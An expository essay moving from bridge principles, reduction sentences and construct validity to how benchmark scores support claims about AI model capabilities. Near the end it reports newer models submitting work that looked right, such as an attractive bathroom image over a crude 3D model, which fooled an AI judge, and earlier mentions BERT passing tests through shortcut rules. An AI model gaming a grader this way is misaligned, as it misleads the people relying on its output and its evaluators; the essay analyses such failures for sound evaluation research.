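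Suppose we now hear a clunk that is four times as likely if the bolt is in the frame as if it is not. This raises the probability that the bolt is in the frame from 50 to 80 per cent. To find the probability that the door is locked, we add a times the probability that the bolt is not in the frame, where a is the probability that the door is locked when the bolt is not in the frame. If a is 0.5, the clunk raises the probability that the door is locked from 75 per cent (50 + 0.5 × 50) to 90 per cent (80 + 0.5 × 20).

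Suppose that instead of hearing the clunk, we see that a warning lamp is on, and that the lamp is four times as likely to be on when the door is locked as when it is unlocked. If a is 0.5, a door without its bolt in the frame is locked half the time, so the lamp is 2.5 times as likely to be on for such a door as for an unlocked one. The odds that the bolt is in the frame are therefore 4 to 2.5, a probability of about 62 per cent.

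| Value of a | Probability of "locked", before and after the clunk | Probability of "bolt in the frame", before and after seeing the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% to 80% | 50% to 80% |
| 0.1 | 55% to 82% | 50% to 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% to 90% | 50% to 62% |
| 0.9 | 95% to 98% | 50% to 52% |

Even when the link is one-way, evidence for either property supports the other, but this support weakens as a rises. When a is high, the door would probably be locked anyway, so evidence about the bolt adds little support for the door being locked, and evidence that the door is locked reveals little about the bolt.

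If we find that the bolt is not in the frame, we can be sure the door is unlocked only if a is 0, because that inference needs a downward link.

### Giving the bridge principle its own probability

Changing the zero to a removes the equivalence, but Tešić thinks this is not enough, because the bridge principle is still missing from the network and H* must now always be more probable than L*. Tešić adds the bridge principle to the network as a separate claim, B, with its own probability b. H* is certain if L* and B are both true, and has probability a otherwise. Scientists can then disagree about B, or change their minds about it as evidence comes in.

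In the door example, B is the principle that a bolt in the frame locks the door. We might doubt B if the frame looks rotten. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.7. The clunk then raises the probability that the door is locked from 41.5 to 60.4 per cent. This gain of about 19 percentage points is 70 per cent of the 27 points we would gain if we were certain of B.

Tešić proves that more support passes between the theories in each direction when the bridge principle is more probable and the other values are fixed. Sahotra Sarkar asked whether evidence for one theory adds anything to the evidence scientists already have for the other. The proofs show that it does, under the same conditions as before.

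These probabilities suit doors better than gases. Any two of the mechanical equation pV = 2E/3, the postulate 2E/3 = kT and the gas law pV = kT imply the third. So if the postulate is true and the mechanical equation is false, the gas law must be false, and its probability is 0 instead of a. Tešić avoids this zero because it would mean that the gas law and the postulate together entail the mechanical equation, but they do. The reduction can still have a direction, because the kinetic theory entails the mechanical equation but not vice versa.

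If pV = 2E/3 is true and the postulate is false, the gas law must also be false. Correcting both probabilities overturns Tešić's result that b does not affect whether evidence for pV = 2E/3 supports the gas law at all. Suppose the gas law has a probability of 0.1 if pV = 2E/3 and the postulate are both false. Evidence for pV = 2E/3 then supports the gas law only if the postulate has a probability above about 9 per cent. This makes sense, because someone who is almost sure that the postulate is false should become less confident in the gas law on learning that pV = 2E/3.

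We can also use Bayesian reasoning to ask how strongly a successful prediction supports the bridge principle itself. Suppose a physicist gives a link an even chance of being true, and the link guarantees that two measurements will match. If the measurements had a 90 per cent chance of matching even with the link false, a match raises the link's probability only to about 53 per cent. If that chance was 1 per cent, a match raises it to about 99 per cent. When a postulate is chosen to make two equations agree, their agreement is therefore weak evidence for it, since some such postulate was almost bound to be available. The agreement between independent ways of counting molecules is much stronger evidence, because it would be very unlikely if kinetic theory were badly wrong.

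### Matches that happen by chance

Some accounts of reduction rely on matching structures instead of deriving laws. In 1967, Patrick Suppes suggested that many people would accept that psychology reduces to physiology if we could construct an isomorphic model within physiology for every model of a psychological theory. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their members one to one so that the same relations hold among corresponding members.

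Carlos Moulines objected in 1984 that this condition ignores what the two structures are about. He wrote that a relation between two sets of structures could exist, "perhaps by chance having the mathematical properties we require of reduction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We would learn nothing about the world from such a match.

Matches of this kind are easy to produce. We could pair each day of the week with one of seven coins in a drawer, and say that one coin "precedes" another if its day comes earlier. The coins would then have the same structure as the week, but we would have learned nothing about coins or days. *On the Unity and Continuity of Science* raises the same problem for structural realism, the view that a new theory must preserve the formal structure of the one it replaces. If structure is only a pattern of relations, this continuity between theories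 is "intolerably cheap".

Moulines (2006), in *Ontology, reduction, emergence*, requires the things in the higher-level theory's models to be built from the things in the lower-level theory's models by repeatedly forming pairs and collections. Mathematicians call the results echelon-sets. For example, we can treat a gas as a set of molecules and temperature as a property of such sets. The requirement rules out reducing gases to coins. But a set of molecules also has a total mass and a total momentum, so the requirement does not determine which of its properties corresponds to temperature.

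### The justification gap

Lorenzetti argues that both mathematical maps and bridge laws leave a "justification gap", because neither comes with a reason for choosing that link over an arbitrary one. In an example Lorenzetti takes from Joshua Rosaler, quantum mechanics represents a particle by a wave. If the wave is concentrated in a small enough region, its centre moves almost exactly as a classical particle would under Newton's laws. Physicists can therefore map the quantum model onto the classical one. Lorenzetti asks why this map shows that the classical system reduces to the quantum one, when other maps between the models would not.

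The same question arises for the temperature postulate. The postulate lets us derive the gas law, but that is not enough to answer the question, since the premise about Jupiter's moons also let us derive it.

Lorenzetti's solution is functionalism, the view that to be something is to play its role. Kim's functional reduction rests on the same idea. The map shows that the concentrated wave moves as Newton's laws describe, so if being a classical particle is just moving that way, the wave counts as one. For temperature, Lorenzetti assumes for the sake of argument that the gas law, pV = kT, specifies the role. Molecular energy plays that role, up to a constant factor, because pV = 2E/3.

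Eleanor Knox and David Wallace agree that physicists often define things by their roles, but argue that such definitions are separate from reduction. On their view, to be a liquid is to obey the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They hold that the reduction is complete once physicists have derived from microphysics that a large collection of molecules obeys these equations. Lorenzetti replies that the derivation counts as a reduction only because of the definition. Both sides need the definition and the derivation to conclude that the molecules form a liquid, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call the definition part of the reduction.

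Lorenzetti doesn't claim that functionalism is the only possible solution, and accepts that it works only if we have described the property's role correctly. The gas law specifies temperature's role only by its relation to pressure and volume. For one mole of gas, the quantity pV/k also has exactly that relation to them, but only because we defined it that way. Matching a role with so little detail is weak evidence for a bridge principle, for the same reason that agreement between two equations is weak evidence for a postulate chosen to make them agree.

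The more of temperature's behavior mean molecular energy has to match, the more chances the proposed link has to fail. Temperature also evens out when two bodies are in contact for long enough, as when a hot iron rod cools in a bucket of cold water. Tešić, following the physicist Richard Feynman, argues that mean molecular energy does the same. In the example, a piston that slides without friction separates two gases. It moves until the pressures on its two sides are equal. But a few fast molecules can exert the same pressure as many slow ones, so the molecules on one side may still have more energy on average. Their impacts make the piston jiggle, which passes energy to the molecules on the other side until the mean energy per molecule is the same on both sides. This argument supports the postulate better than temperature's role in the gas law does alone, because nobody chose the postulate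 to produce this match.

The functionalist solution is harder to apply when scientists do not agree on the role. Sticker gives the example of chemical bonds, which chemists analyse with four methods: molecular orbital theory, valence bond theory, natural bond orbital analysis and atoms-in-molecules analysis. These can give incompatible descriptions of the bonds in a molecule even when its quantum state is fully specified, and Sticker argues that quantum mechanics does not favour any of them. A functionalist could try to choose the method that best fits what chemists expect of bonds, such as holding atoms together at certain distances. But if different methods fit different parts of that role, the evidence may not support a single bridge principle for "chemical bond".

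## How can a test reveal a capability it does not define?

Scientists often have a test for something without a definition of it. Chemists, for example, can measure the energy needed to pull two atoms apart even if they disagree about what a chemical bond is. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap showed that we can have a test without a definition even for a word as ordinary as "soluble".

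### The burnt match

"Soluble" is a disposition term, which means that it describes how a thing reacts under certain conditions. "Fragile" and "visible" are others. "Soluble" looks easy to define:

x is soluble in water if and only if, whenever someone puts x in water, x dissolves.

Suppose a wooden match burned up completely yesterday without ever having been in water. Wood doesn't dissolve, so the match was not soluble, but the definition implies that it was. The conditional is false only if the match was at some time put in water and failed to dissolve, which never happened. The definition also makes a gold ring soluble if its owners always keep it dry.

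Hempel found the same problem in psychology in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). Edward Tolman and two colleagues had explained what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain place. They considered a hungry rat that has learned to run along a path, finds it blocked, and can choose among several others. If it expects food at that place, it takes the path that points straight there. If we treat this conditional as a definition, every rat that has never been in the maze counts as expecting food there.

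An obvious repair is to define a soluble thing as one that *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. The match would not have dissolved, so it correctly counts as not soluble. Hempel considered a repair of this kind but thought the idea of causal necessity behind it was too unclear. His objection was stronger in 1958 than it is now, because philosophers have since developed much more precise accounts of what "would" means.

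But conditionals with "would" have problems too. In C. B. Martin's example, a dead wire is attached to a device that would make it live the instant anything touched it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, even though the wire is not live now. Mellor, in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, answers objections to such conditionals by replacing them with the kind of sentence Carnap had proposed.

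### Reduction sentences

Carnap's solution is to put the test at the front:

If someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves.

He calls this a reduction sentence. Let T mean that someone runs the test, R that the thing gives the required result, and F that it has the property. The definition has the form "F if and only if (if T, then R)", while the reduction sentence has the form "if T, then (F if and only if R)". They agree about everything that goes into water and disagree about the match:

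| | Definition | Reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar lump that dissolves in water | soluble | soluble |
| Pebble that stays whole in water | not soluble | not soluble |
| Match that never goes into water | soluble | left open |

The reduction sentence is true of the match whether or not we call it soluble, because the sentence's if-part is false. The sentence therefore gives "soluble" only part of its meaning. Martin's wire is no longer a problem either, because a similar sentence for "live" does not apply until someone touches the wire, and by then the wire is live.

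We could settle the open cases with a definition. For example, we could call a thing soluble only if someone has put it in water and it dissolved, but then the sugar in the cupboard would not count as soluble. Carnap thinks scientists would rather leave such cases open until they know more. They can then add to what they have said instead of withdrawing it.

One useful addition is the law that two bodies made of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so the match was insoluble. We still can't use the law to determine whether a substance is soluble if no sample of it has ever been in water.

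Carnap says that scientists discover such laws in the cases they can test, and then extend them to other cases by convention. This seems to leave too much to convention, because a chemist who says the match was insoluble is making a claim about what water would have done to it, and that claim could be false even if everyone agreed to accept it.

The Vienna Circle had hoped to translate all of science into one language. Carnap concluded that scientists can use observation to apply terms introduced through reduction sentences, but cannot in general replace those terms with observational ones. He therefore gave up his 1928 claim that every scientific sentence can be translated into sentences about perceptions.

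### Tests that nobody can run

A reduction sentence is useful as a test only if we can bring about the conditions it mentions. Carnap imagines a disease that causes a symptom in only some patients. Doctors might call people "prone" if they would show the symptom on catching the disease. But if doctors don't know how to produce the disease, they can only wait to see who catches it. Carnap says proneness is then confirmable but not testable.

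Doctors might later find a certain chemical in the blood of every patient who shows the symptom and of no patient who doesn't. They could then use a blood test to identify prone people who have never had the disease. The test relies on a law, not on a definition of proneness. Doctors have checked that law only in people who caught the disease, so the test could give wrong results if healthy people's blood is different.

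### When two tests conflict

The tests for having a property and for lacking it need not be the same. Carnap allows a pair of one-way sentences, which he calls a reduction pair. For the ability to swim, we might propose:

- If someone enters a deep pool and crosses it unaided, that person can swim.
- If someone lies still in the water and sinks, that person cannot swim.

Some lean, muscular people can cross the pool easily but sink when they lie still. The two sentences together imply that such a person both can and cannot swim. Adopting both therefore commits us to the factual claim that nobody who crosses the pool unaided also sinks when lying still. That claim is false, so we have to drop one of the sentences, clearly the second.

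Carnap says that a single two-way sentence makes no factual claim, because a thing can't both dissolve and not dissolve in the same test. But his sentence about solubility covers every occasion on which a thing is put into water, so it implies that nothing fails to dissolve on one occasion and then dissolves on another. A sugar lump can do that if the first glass of water is already saturated with sugar. The same problem arises when someone gets a test question wrong in the morning and right in the afternoon without having learned anything in between.

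Several tests for one property can also support one another. We can measure the strength of an electric current by how much it heats a wire, how far it turns a magnetic needle, or how much silver it deposits from a solution in a minute. If we adopt a two-way sentence for each method, the sentences together imply that a certain turn of the needle goes with a certain amount of silver. If the methods kept disagreeing, we would have reason to doubt that they measured the same quantity.

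If the tests disagree only occasionally, as when a magnetic storm disturbs the needle, physicists blame the storm and don't conclude that the current has two strengths. Hempel reports that by 1956 Carnap had come to hold that scientists use such tests with an unspoken exception for disturbing factors, so that for most theoretical terms no single result is conclusive.

### Hempel's bridge principles

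Hempel later used the term "bridge principles" for the links between a theory and the phenomena it explains. In his account, as Lutz (2024) describes it in *On Hempel on Hempel*, a theory consists of internal principles, which describe things such as molecules in the theory's own terms, and bridge principles, which connect those terms to ones that scientists understood before the theory existed. According to *Theories in Science*, a set of lecture notes, Hempel required bridge principles because a theory without them could neither explain anything nor be tested.

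Unlike Nagel's, these links do not have to connect two theories. But the two uses of "bridge principle" overlap, because the terms scientists already understood may come from an earlier theory. The temperature postulate, for example, is a bridge principle in both senses.

In *Provisoes*, Hempel (1988) shows how hard it is to state such a link without exceptions. We infer that a metal bar is a magnet when iron filings cling to it, but the bar could be lead covered in glue, or a magnet could be hidden under the board it rests on. The reverse link, that filings cling to any magnet, also has exceptions, since a strong air current might blow them away. To use either link, we have to assume that nothing is interfering in the case at hand. Hempel calls this assumption a proviso, and the theory of magnetism does not guarantee that it holds.

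### Construct validity

Psychologists face this problem with most of what they want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in test performance. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the intended construct. The question of construct validity arises when no single result or set of tasks adequately defines the construct.

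They imagine a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, so the psychologist checks what else the scores correlate with. The scores correlate with acquaintances' ratings of how tense a student is and with the extent to which painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but they have almost no correlation with the student's career aims. Anxiety fits this pattern much better than ambition does.

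A test of anxiety gets its support from a whole set of laws about anxiety, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. Two psychologists who accept different laws may disagree about whether a test is valid. For example, the same evidence that a test measures aggression may convince a psychologist who counts hidden hostility as aggression but not one who counts only open attacks.

A test can become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to judge it. People could originally tell hot from cold only by touch, and nobody would have adopted the mercury thermometer if it had disagreed with touch completely. But it gave more regular results, such as showing that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same temperature. When the two disagree now, we trust the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl think something similar happened with intelligence tests, which first had to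 agree with teachers' opinions and later were trusted over them. That comparison is less convincing, because psychologists had no theory of intelligence as successful as the kinetic theory, which explained why thermometers work.

If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the supposed laws may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. We can't tell which from the failure alone. Suppose patients with anxiety disorders scored no higher than other people on the anxiety test. We could give up the test or change the theory of anxiety, but in either case Cronbach and Meehl would require new data to check the revision.

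They also say that psychologists validate "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. This matters even for a test with only two results, because a pass and a fail can support different inferences.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A capability is what a person or system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it did on one test. In a rule-in inference, we conclude from a pass that the capability is present, which requires the premise that whatever passes has the capability. In a rule-out inference, we conclude from a fail that the capability is absent, which requires the premise that whatever has the capability passes.

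Each premise links performance and capability in only one direction, much like the upward and downward links used in deriving laws. Neither inference needs a biconditional, and evidence for one premise is not evidence for the other.

Crossing a deep pool unaided is a good rule-in test for swimming, since it is very hard to do by luck. It is a poor rule-out test, because a good swimmer might get a cramp or refuse to jump in. Suppose instead that the test is to keep one's head above water for five seconds by any means. If every swimmer who tries can do this, anyone who tries and fails cannot swim. But many people who can't swim could also pass by thrashing about, so watching a thousand swimmers pass would not show that those who pass can swim.

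We can use the two tests together. People who cross the pool can swim, and people who go under within five seconds cannot. If someone stays up for five seconds but doesn't cross the pool, the question of whether they can swim remains undecided, as it did with the match that never went into water.

### Replacing certainty with probability

With most tests, neither inference is certain. Suppose 1,000 students answer one multiple-choice question about quadratic equations, with five possible answers. 300 of them can solve such equations and 700 cannot. The 300 choose the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The other 700 guess, so they are right 20 per cent of the time.

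Of the 300 capable students, 270 pass and 30 fail. Of the other 700, 140 pass and 560 fail. A pass therefore raises the probability that a given student is capable from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent (270 of the 410 who pass), and a fail lowers it to about 5 per cent (30 of the 590 who fail).

The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a student is capable start at 3 to 7. A pass multiplies them by 4.5, which is the capable students' pass rate divided by the other students' pass rate (90/20). A fail multiplies them by one eighth, the same ratio for failure rates (10/80). This test is therefore better at ruling the capability out than at ruling it in.

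The next table varies the figures. The first row is the original case.

| Probability before the test | Pass rate if capable | Pass rate if not | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 95% | 4% |
| 30% | 99% | 20% | 68% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 20% | 95% | 33% |

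We learn more from a pass if people without the capability rarely pass. Cutting their pass rate from 20 to 2 per cent raises the probability that someone who passes has the capability from 66 to 95 per cent, but hardly changes what we learn from a fail. We learn more from a fail if capable people rarely fail. Raising their pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the probability that someone who fails has the capability to about a tenth of what it was, but adds only two points to the probability for someone who passes.

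The two premises from the last section are the limiting cases. If nobody without the capability can pass, passing proves that a person has it, even if half of all capable people fail. If every capable person passes, failing proves that a person lacks it.

Both inferences depend on the starting probability that a student is capable. If only 5 per cent of students are capable, most of those who pass were guessing. If 80 per cent are capable, a third of those who fail can solve the equations.

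Making a test stricter often makes a pass better evidence of capability but a fail weaker evidence of its absence. Suppose there are two questions, and a student's result on one doesn't affect the chance of getting the other right. If students must get both right to pass, 81 per cent of capable students pass and 4 per cent of the others do. The probability that a student is capable is then 90 per cent after a pass and 8 per cent after a fail. If one right answer is enough, those probabilities are 54 per cent and 0.7 per cent. A school choosing students for an advanced class might prefer the strict rule, while one looking for students who need extra lessons might prefer the lenient one.

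### Where the pass rates come from

The theory behind a test rarely includes these rates. As Hempel points out, the theory of magnetism does not cover how often an air current will blow the filings off a magnet. Algebra does not cover how many capable students will misread a question. To find out, we need students whose ability we have established in some other way, perhaps with a longer exam. But then we need to know how well that exam measures the ability.

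The rates can also differ between groups. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which many errors come from misreading the questions. Suppose that poor readers who can solve quadratic equations pass our original one-question test only half the time. If 30 per cent of the poor readers are capable and the rest still guess, a poor reader who fails has a 21 per cent probability of being capable, instead of 5 per cent.

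Cronbach and Meehl note that if coaching improves students' test results but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of what they can do in school. If coaching in test-taking tricks raised the pass rate of incapable students to 60 per cent, a student who passed would have only a 39 per cent probability of being capable. Someone still using the pass rates from before the coaching would put it at 66 per cent. Pass rates measured on students are even less reliable for a very different test-taker, such as an AI model, which may pass or fail for reasons that don't apply to people.

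## What do test results show about what an AI model can do?

Suppose we give a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, 100 sums such as 23 + 34. It gets 40 right when we ask for the answer alone and 95 right when we ask it to work step by step. Both scores are accurate, but they support different conclusions about whether the model can add. To choose between those conclusions, we need to know what it means to have a capability and what links a capability to performance.

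### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. A model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, so they replace trying with a condition on what best explains the model's output. On their analysis, a model can add if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably gives the right sum whenever its output is best explained as directed at adding. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text.

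We can test whether a model is adding by changing the input. If it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", we can change 23 to 24, and separately replace "+" with "plus". A model that is adding should change its answer in the first case but not in the second. Suppose instead that the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model again answers 57, which is correct. But it would also answer 57 if we changed 23 to 24, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

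The same method exposes memorized answers and shortcuts. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues found that its success could largely be explained by simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That rule wrongly implies that if the lawyer saw the judge, the judge saw the lawyer. BERT did worse on examples the researchers designed to make such rules fail.

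To apply the analysis, evaluators ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions. They discard the outputs that fail the explanation test and check how often the rest are right. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. So the model that got 95 sums right can add if those answers pass the explanation test. The score of 40 shows only that one way of asking works badly, just as an expert on Ming vases may miss a forgery in a dark room and still be an expert.

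Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One prompt that works is enough to show that a model can add, but showing that it can't would require knowing that no prompt works. Nobody can try every prompt, so a low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the evaluators have searched hard for a better prompt.

The analysis is less clear when the prompt itself helps solve the problem. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs, so a strategy could compute the sum and add "Hint: 57" to the prompt. If we change 23 to 24 and apply the strategy again, the hint becomes 58 and the model answers 58, as if it were adding. We can detect this by changing the question but not the hint. But if the prompt instead contained a ten-page manual on how to add, the model would pass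 the test, though it seems more natural to say that the model can follow instructions and that the model and the manual together can add.

Harding and Sharadin treat anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and they accept that elaborate software around a model can create a new model. Where a model ends also matters for safety, because a model can still produce harmful text even if a perfect filter keeps the combined system from doing so.

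### Three ways to get from a score to a capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every benchmark score (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) already relies on some theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Most evaluators just average the results. This fits classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random errors that average out to zero. The assumption is reasonable for people, who misread different questions on different days. But a certain phrasing may lower a language model's score every time. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for phrasing:

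φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the model's performance on question i, θᵢ is its capability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the phrasing xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. Inferring θ from φ depends on the assumption that phrasing effects average out to zero across all natural ways of asking the question. Most benchmarks have only one phrasing for each question, and the same people often write all the questions, so the effects may not cancel out.

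One study tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as deciding which of two words has more letters, and compared the original wording of each question with 20 alternatives. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction of the difference depended on the model and the task. On questions about causation, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger one with the original wording but lower with the alternatives. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the gaps were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures may no longer be typical.

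How well a model does on average across phrasings is a different question from Harding and Sharadin's. Suppose a model is asked for a sum in three equally common ways, with success rates of 95, 50 and 35 per cent. The average is 60 per cent, but on their conditional analysis the model can add, because it succeeds reliably with one of the phrasings. The 95 per cent matters to a company that writes its own prompts, and the average matters if its customers write them. Someone worried about misuse should look at the success rate with the best prompt an attacker could find.

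Other theories of capability can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. One gives more credit for success on harder questions. Another assumes that each question requires certain skills, and allows for slips by models that have them and lucky guesses by models that don't. Jo and Wilson tried two versions of this second theory, and one gave models much higher scores for social reasoning. That version included general knowledge as a separate skill, so some wrong answers about films could be attributed to a lack of knowledge instead of poor social reasoning. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" that sets out such choices.

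*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, borrows its approach from research comparing the minds of different species. A crow that fails a puzzle may be unable to solve it, or may not be hungry enough to want the reward. Evaluators begin by assigning probabilities to the strategies a model might be using. They then estimate how likely each strategy is to produce the observed results, averaging over anything else that could affect performance, such as the format of the prompt. These likelihoods link the score to the capability.

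For example, suppose a model that can add passes a test 95 per cent of the time if the format suits it and 35 per cent if it doesn't. A model that can't add passes 10 per cent of the time with either format. We start by giving the model an even chance of being able to add:

| What we know about the format | Chance that it can add after a pass | Chance that it can add after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| It suits the model | 90% | 5% |
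| It has an even chance of suiting the model | 87% | 28% |

Not knowing whether a test's format suits the model greatly weakens the evidence from a fail but hardly affects the evidence from a pass. The paper argues that this uncertainty is common with language models. Psychologists know a lot about how attention and motivation affect people's performance, but researchers know much less about what disturbs a model or which strategies it is likely to have learned. The paper concludes that behaviour often can't show which strategy a model is using, so evidence from inside the model should count for more than it does with people.

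Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws. Freiesleben also considers Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in scores, which is hard to establish for "reasoning" in a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the scores, but Freiesleben thinks this leaves it unclear what the test measures.

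On the network approach, researchers first state how they expect reasoning to relate to other capabilities. They might predict, for example, that reasoning scores rise with working memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence. They then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check the predicted correlations across many models. Freiesleben proposes starting from the network psychologists have established for people, so inferring a capability from a score means assuming that human capabilities are a good first guide to those of models. Some studies suggest that language models can reason well with poor working memory, which doesn't fit that network. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, but accepts that the network may have to change.

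The correlations may also be misleading. Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, so scores for two unrelated capabilities could rise together just because the models differ in size. Comparing models of similar size would be a better check.

### Scoring the task as well as the model

Whether a model passes a test depends on both the model and the difficulty of the questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to measure the two separately. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more on one dimension, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or how unusual the task is. For example, if Anne moves Sally's marble in a story while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for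 quantitative reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, after checking on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

They then ran 15 language models on the questions. To find a model's ability on one dimension, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained hundreds of copies of each level 5 question, that percentage would have dropped below 40, but the model's ability would still have been 4.3.

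In the 2026 version of the paper, which appeared in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the scales to explain some puzzling scores. One fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, took four tests that supposedly measure reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Reasoning demands of 0 to 2, far below the model's abilities |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Higher reasoning demands |
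| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning demands of about 4, and sometimes 5 |

The model's ability is between 4.2 and 4.5 on each of the three reasoning scales. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that people who disagree about whether AI can reason are often both partly right, because they are thinking of tests of different difficulty. The claim that a model can reason is therefore incomplete without a difficulty level.

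Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the scales predict success. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict whether the model would get a question right, using the question's demand levels and how hard its answer is to guess. They measured how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and trailed by much more on new benchmarks.

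These predictions assume that a given level of demand is about equally hard for the model wherever it occurs, so that level 4 logic is about as hard in a legal question as in a puzzle. The results suggest that this is roughly true. Demand levels behave somewhat like kinds, since they support predictions about new cases, but the predictions get worse as the new cases become less like the old ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a broader set of questions would remove most of this decline, but they haven't shown it. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now far from the best available.

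### Exam questions and paid work

GPQA, one of the four tests in the table, is a typical exam-style benchmark. Each question has four possible answers, so a computer can mark it and a model that guesses will get about a quarter right. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

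The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, or about 6 of the 240 projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1 per cent in July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

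A pass on one of these projects is much better evidence of useful ability than a correct answer on GPQA, because nobody produces an acceptable floor plan by luck. A fail is harder to interpret, because a project may need dozens of steps and one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a project right, with no chance to correct mistakes. If it gets each step right 83 per cent of the time, it will complete about 2 per cent of such projects. At 96 per cent, it will complete about 44 per cent. The agents that scored low in 2025 may therefore have been able to do most of each job, and the rapid rise in scores since then doesn't necessarily mean that agents suddenly gained a new ability.

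Some of the rise up to mid-2026 may also reflect better testing conditions. For its update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized each draft until the first had fixed the problems. The budget was 50 dollars per project for most models and 150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, this is the right way to find out what a model can do. But to separate the effect of better conditions from that of better models, evaluators would have to run the older models under the new conditions.

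The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it passed about 3 per cent of projects from four earlier AI systems, the same rate as the human evaluators. But the judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The link between the judge's approval and acceptable work held for the systems used to set it up but failed for newer ones, which were better at producing work that looked right. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could track relative progress.

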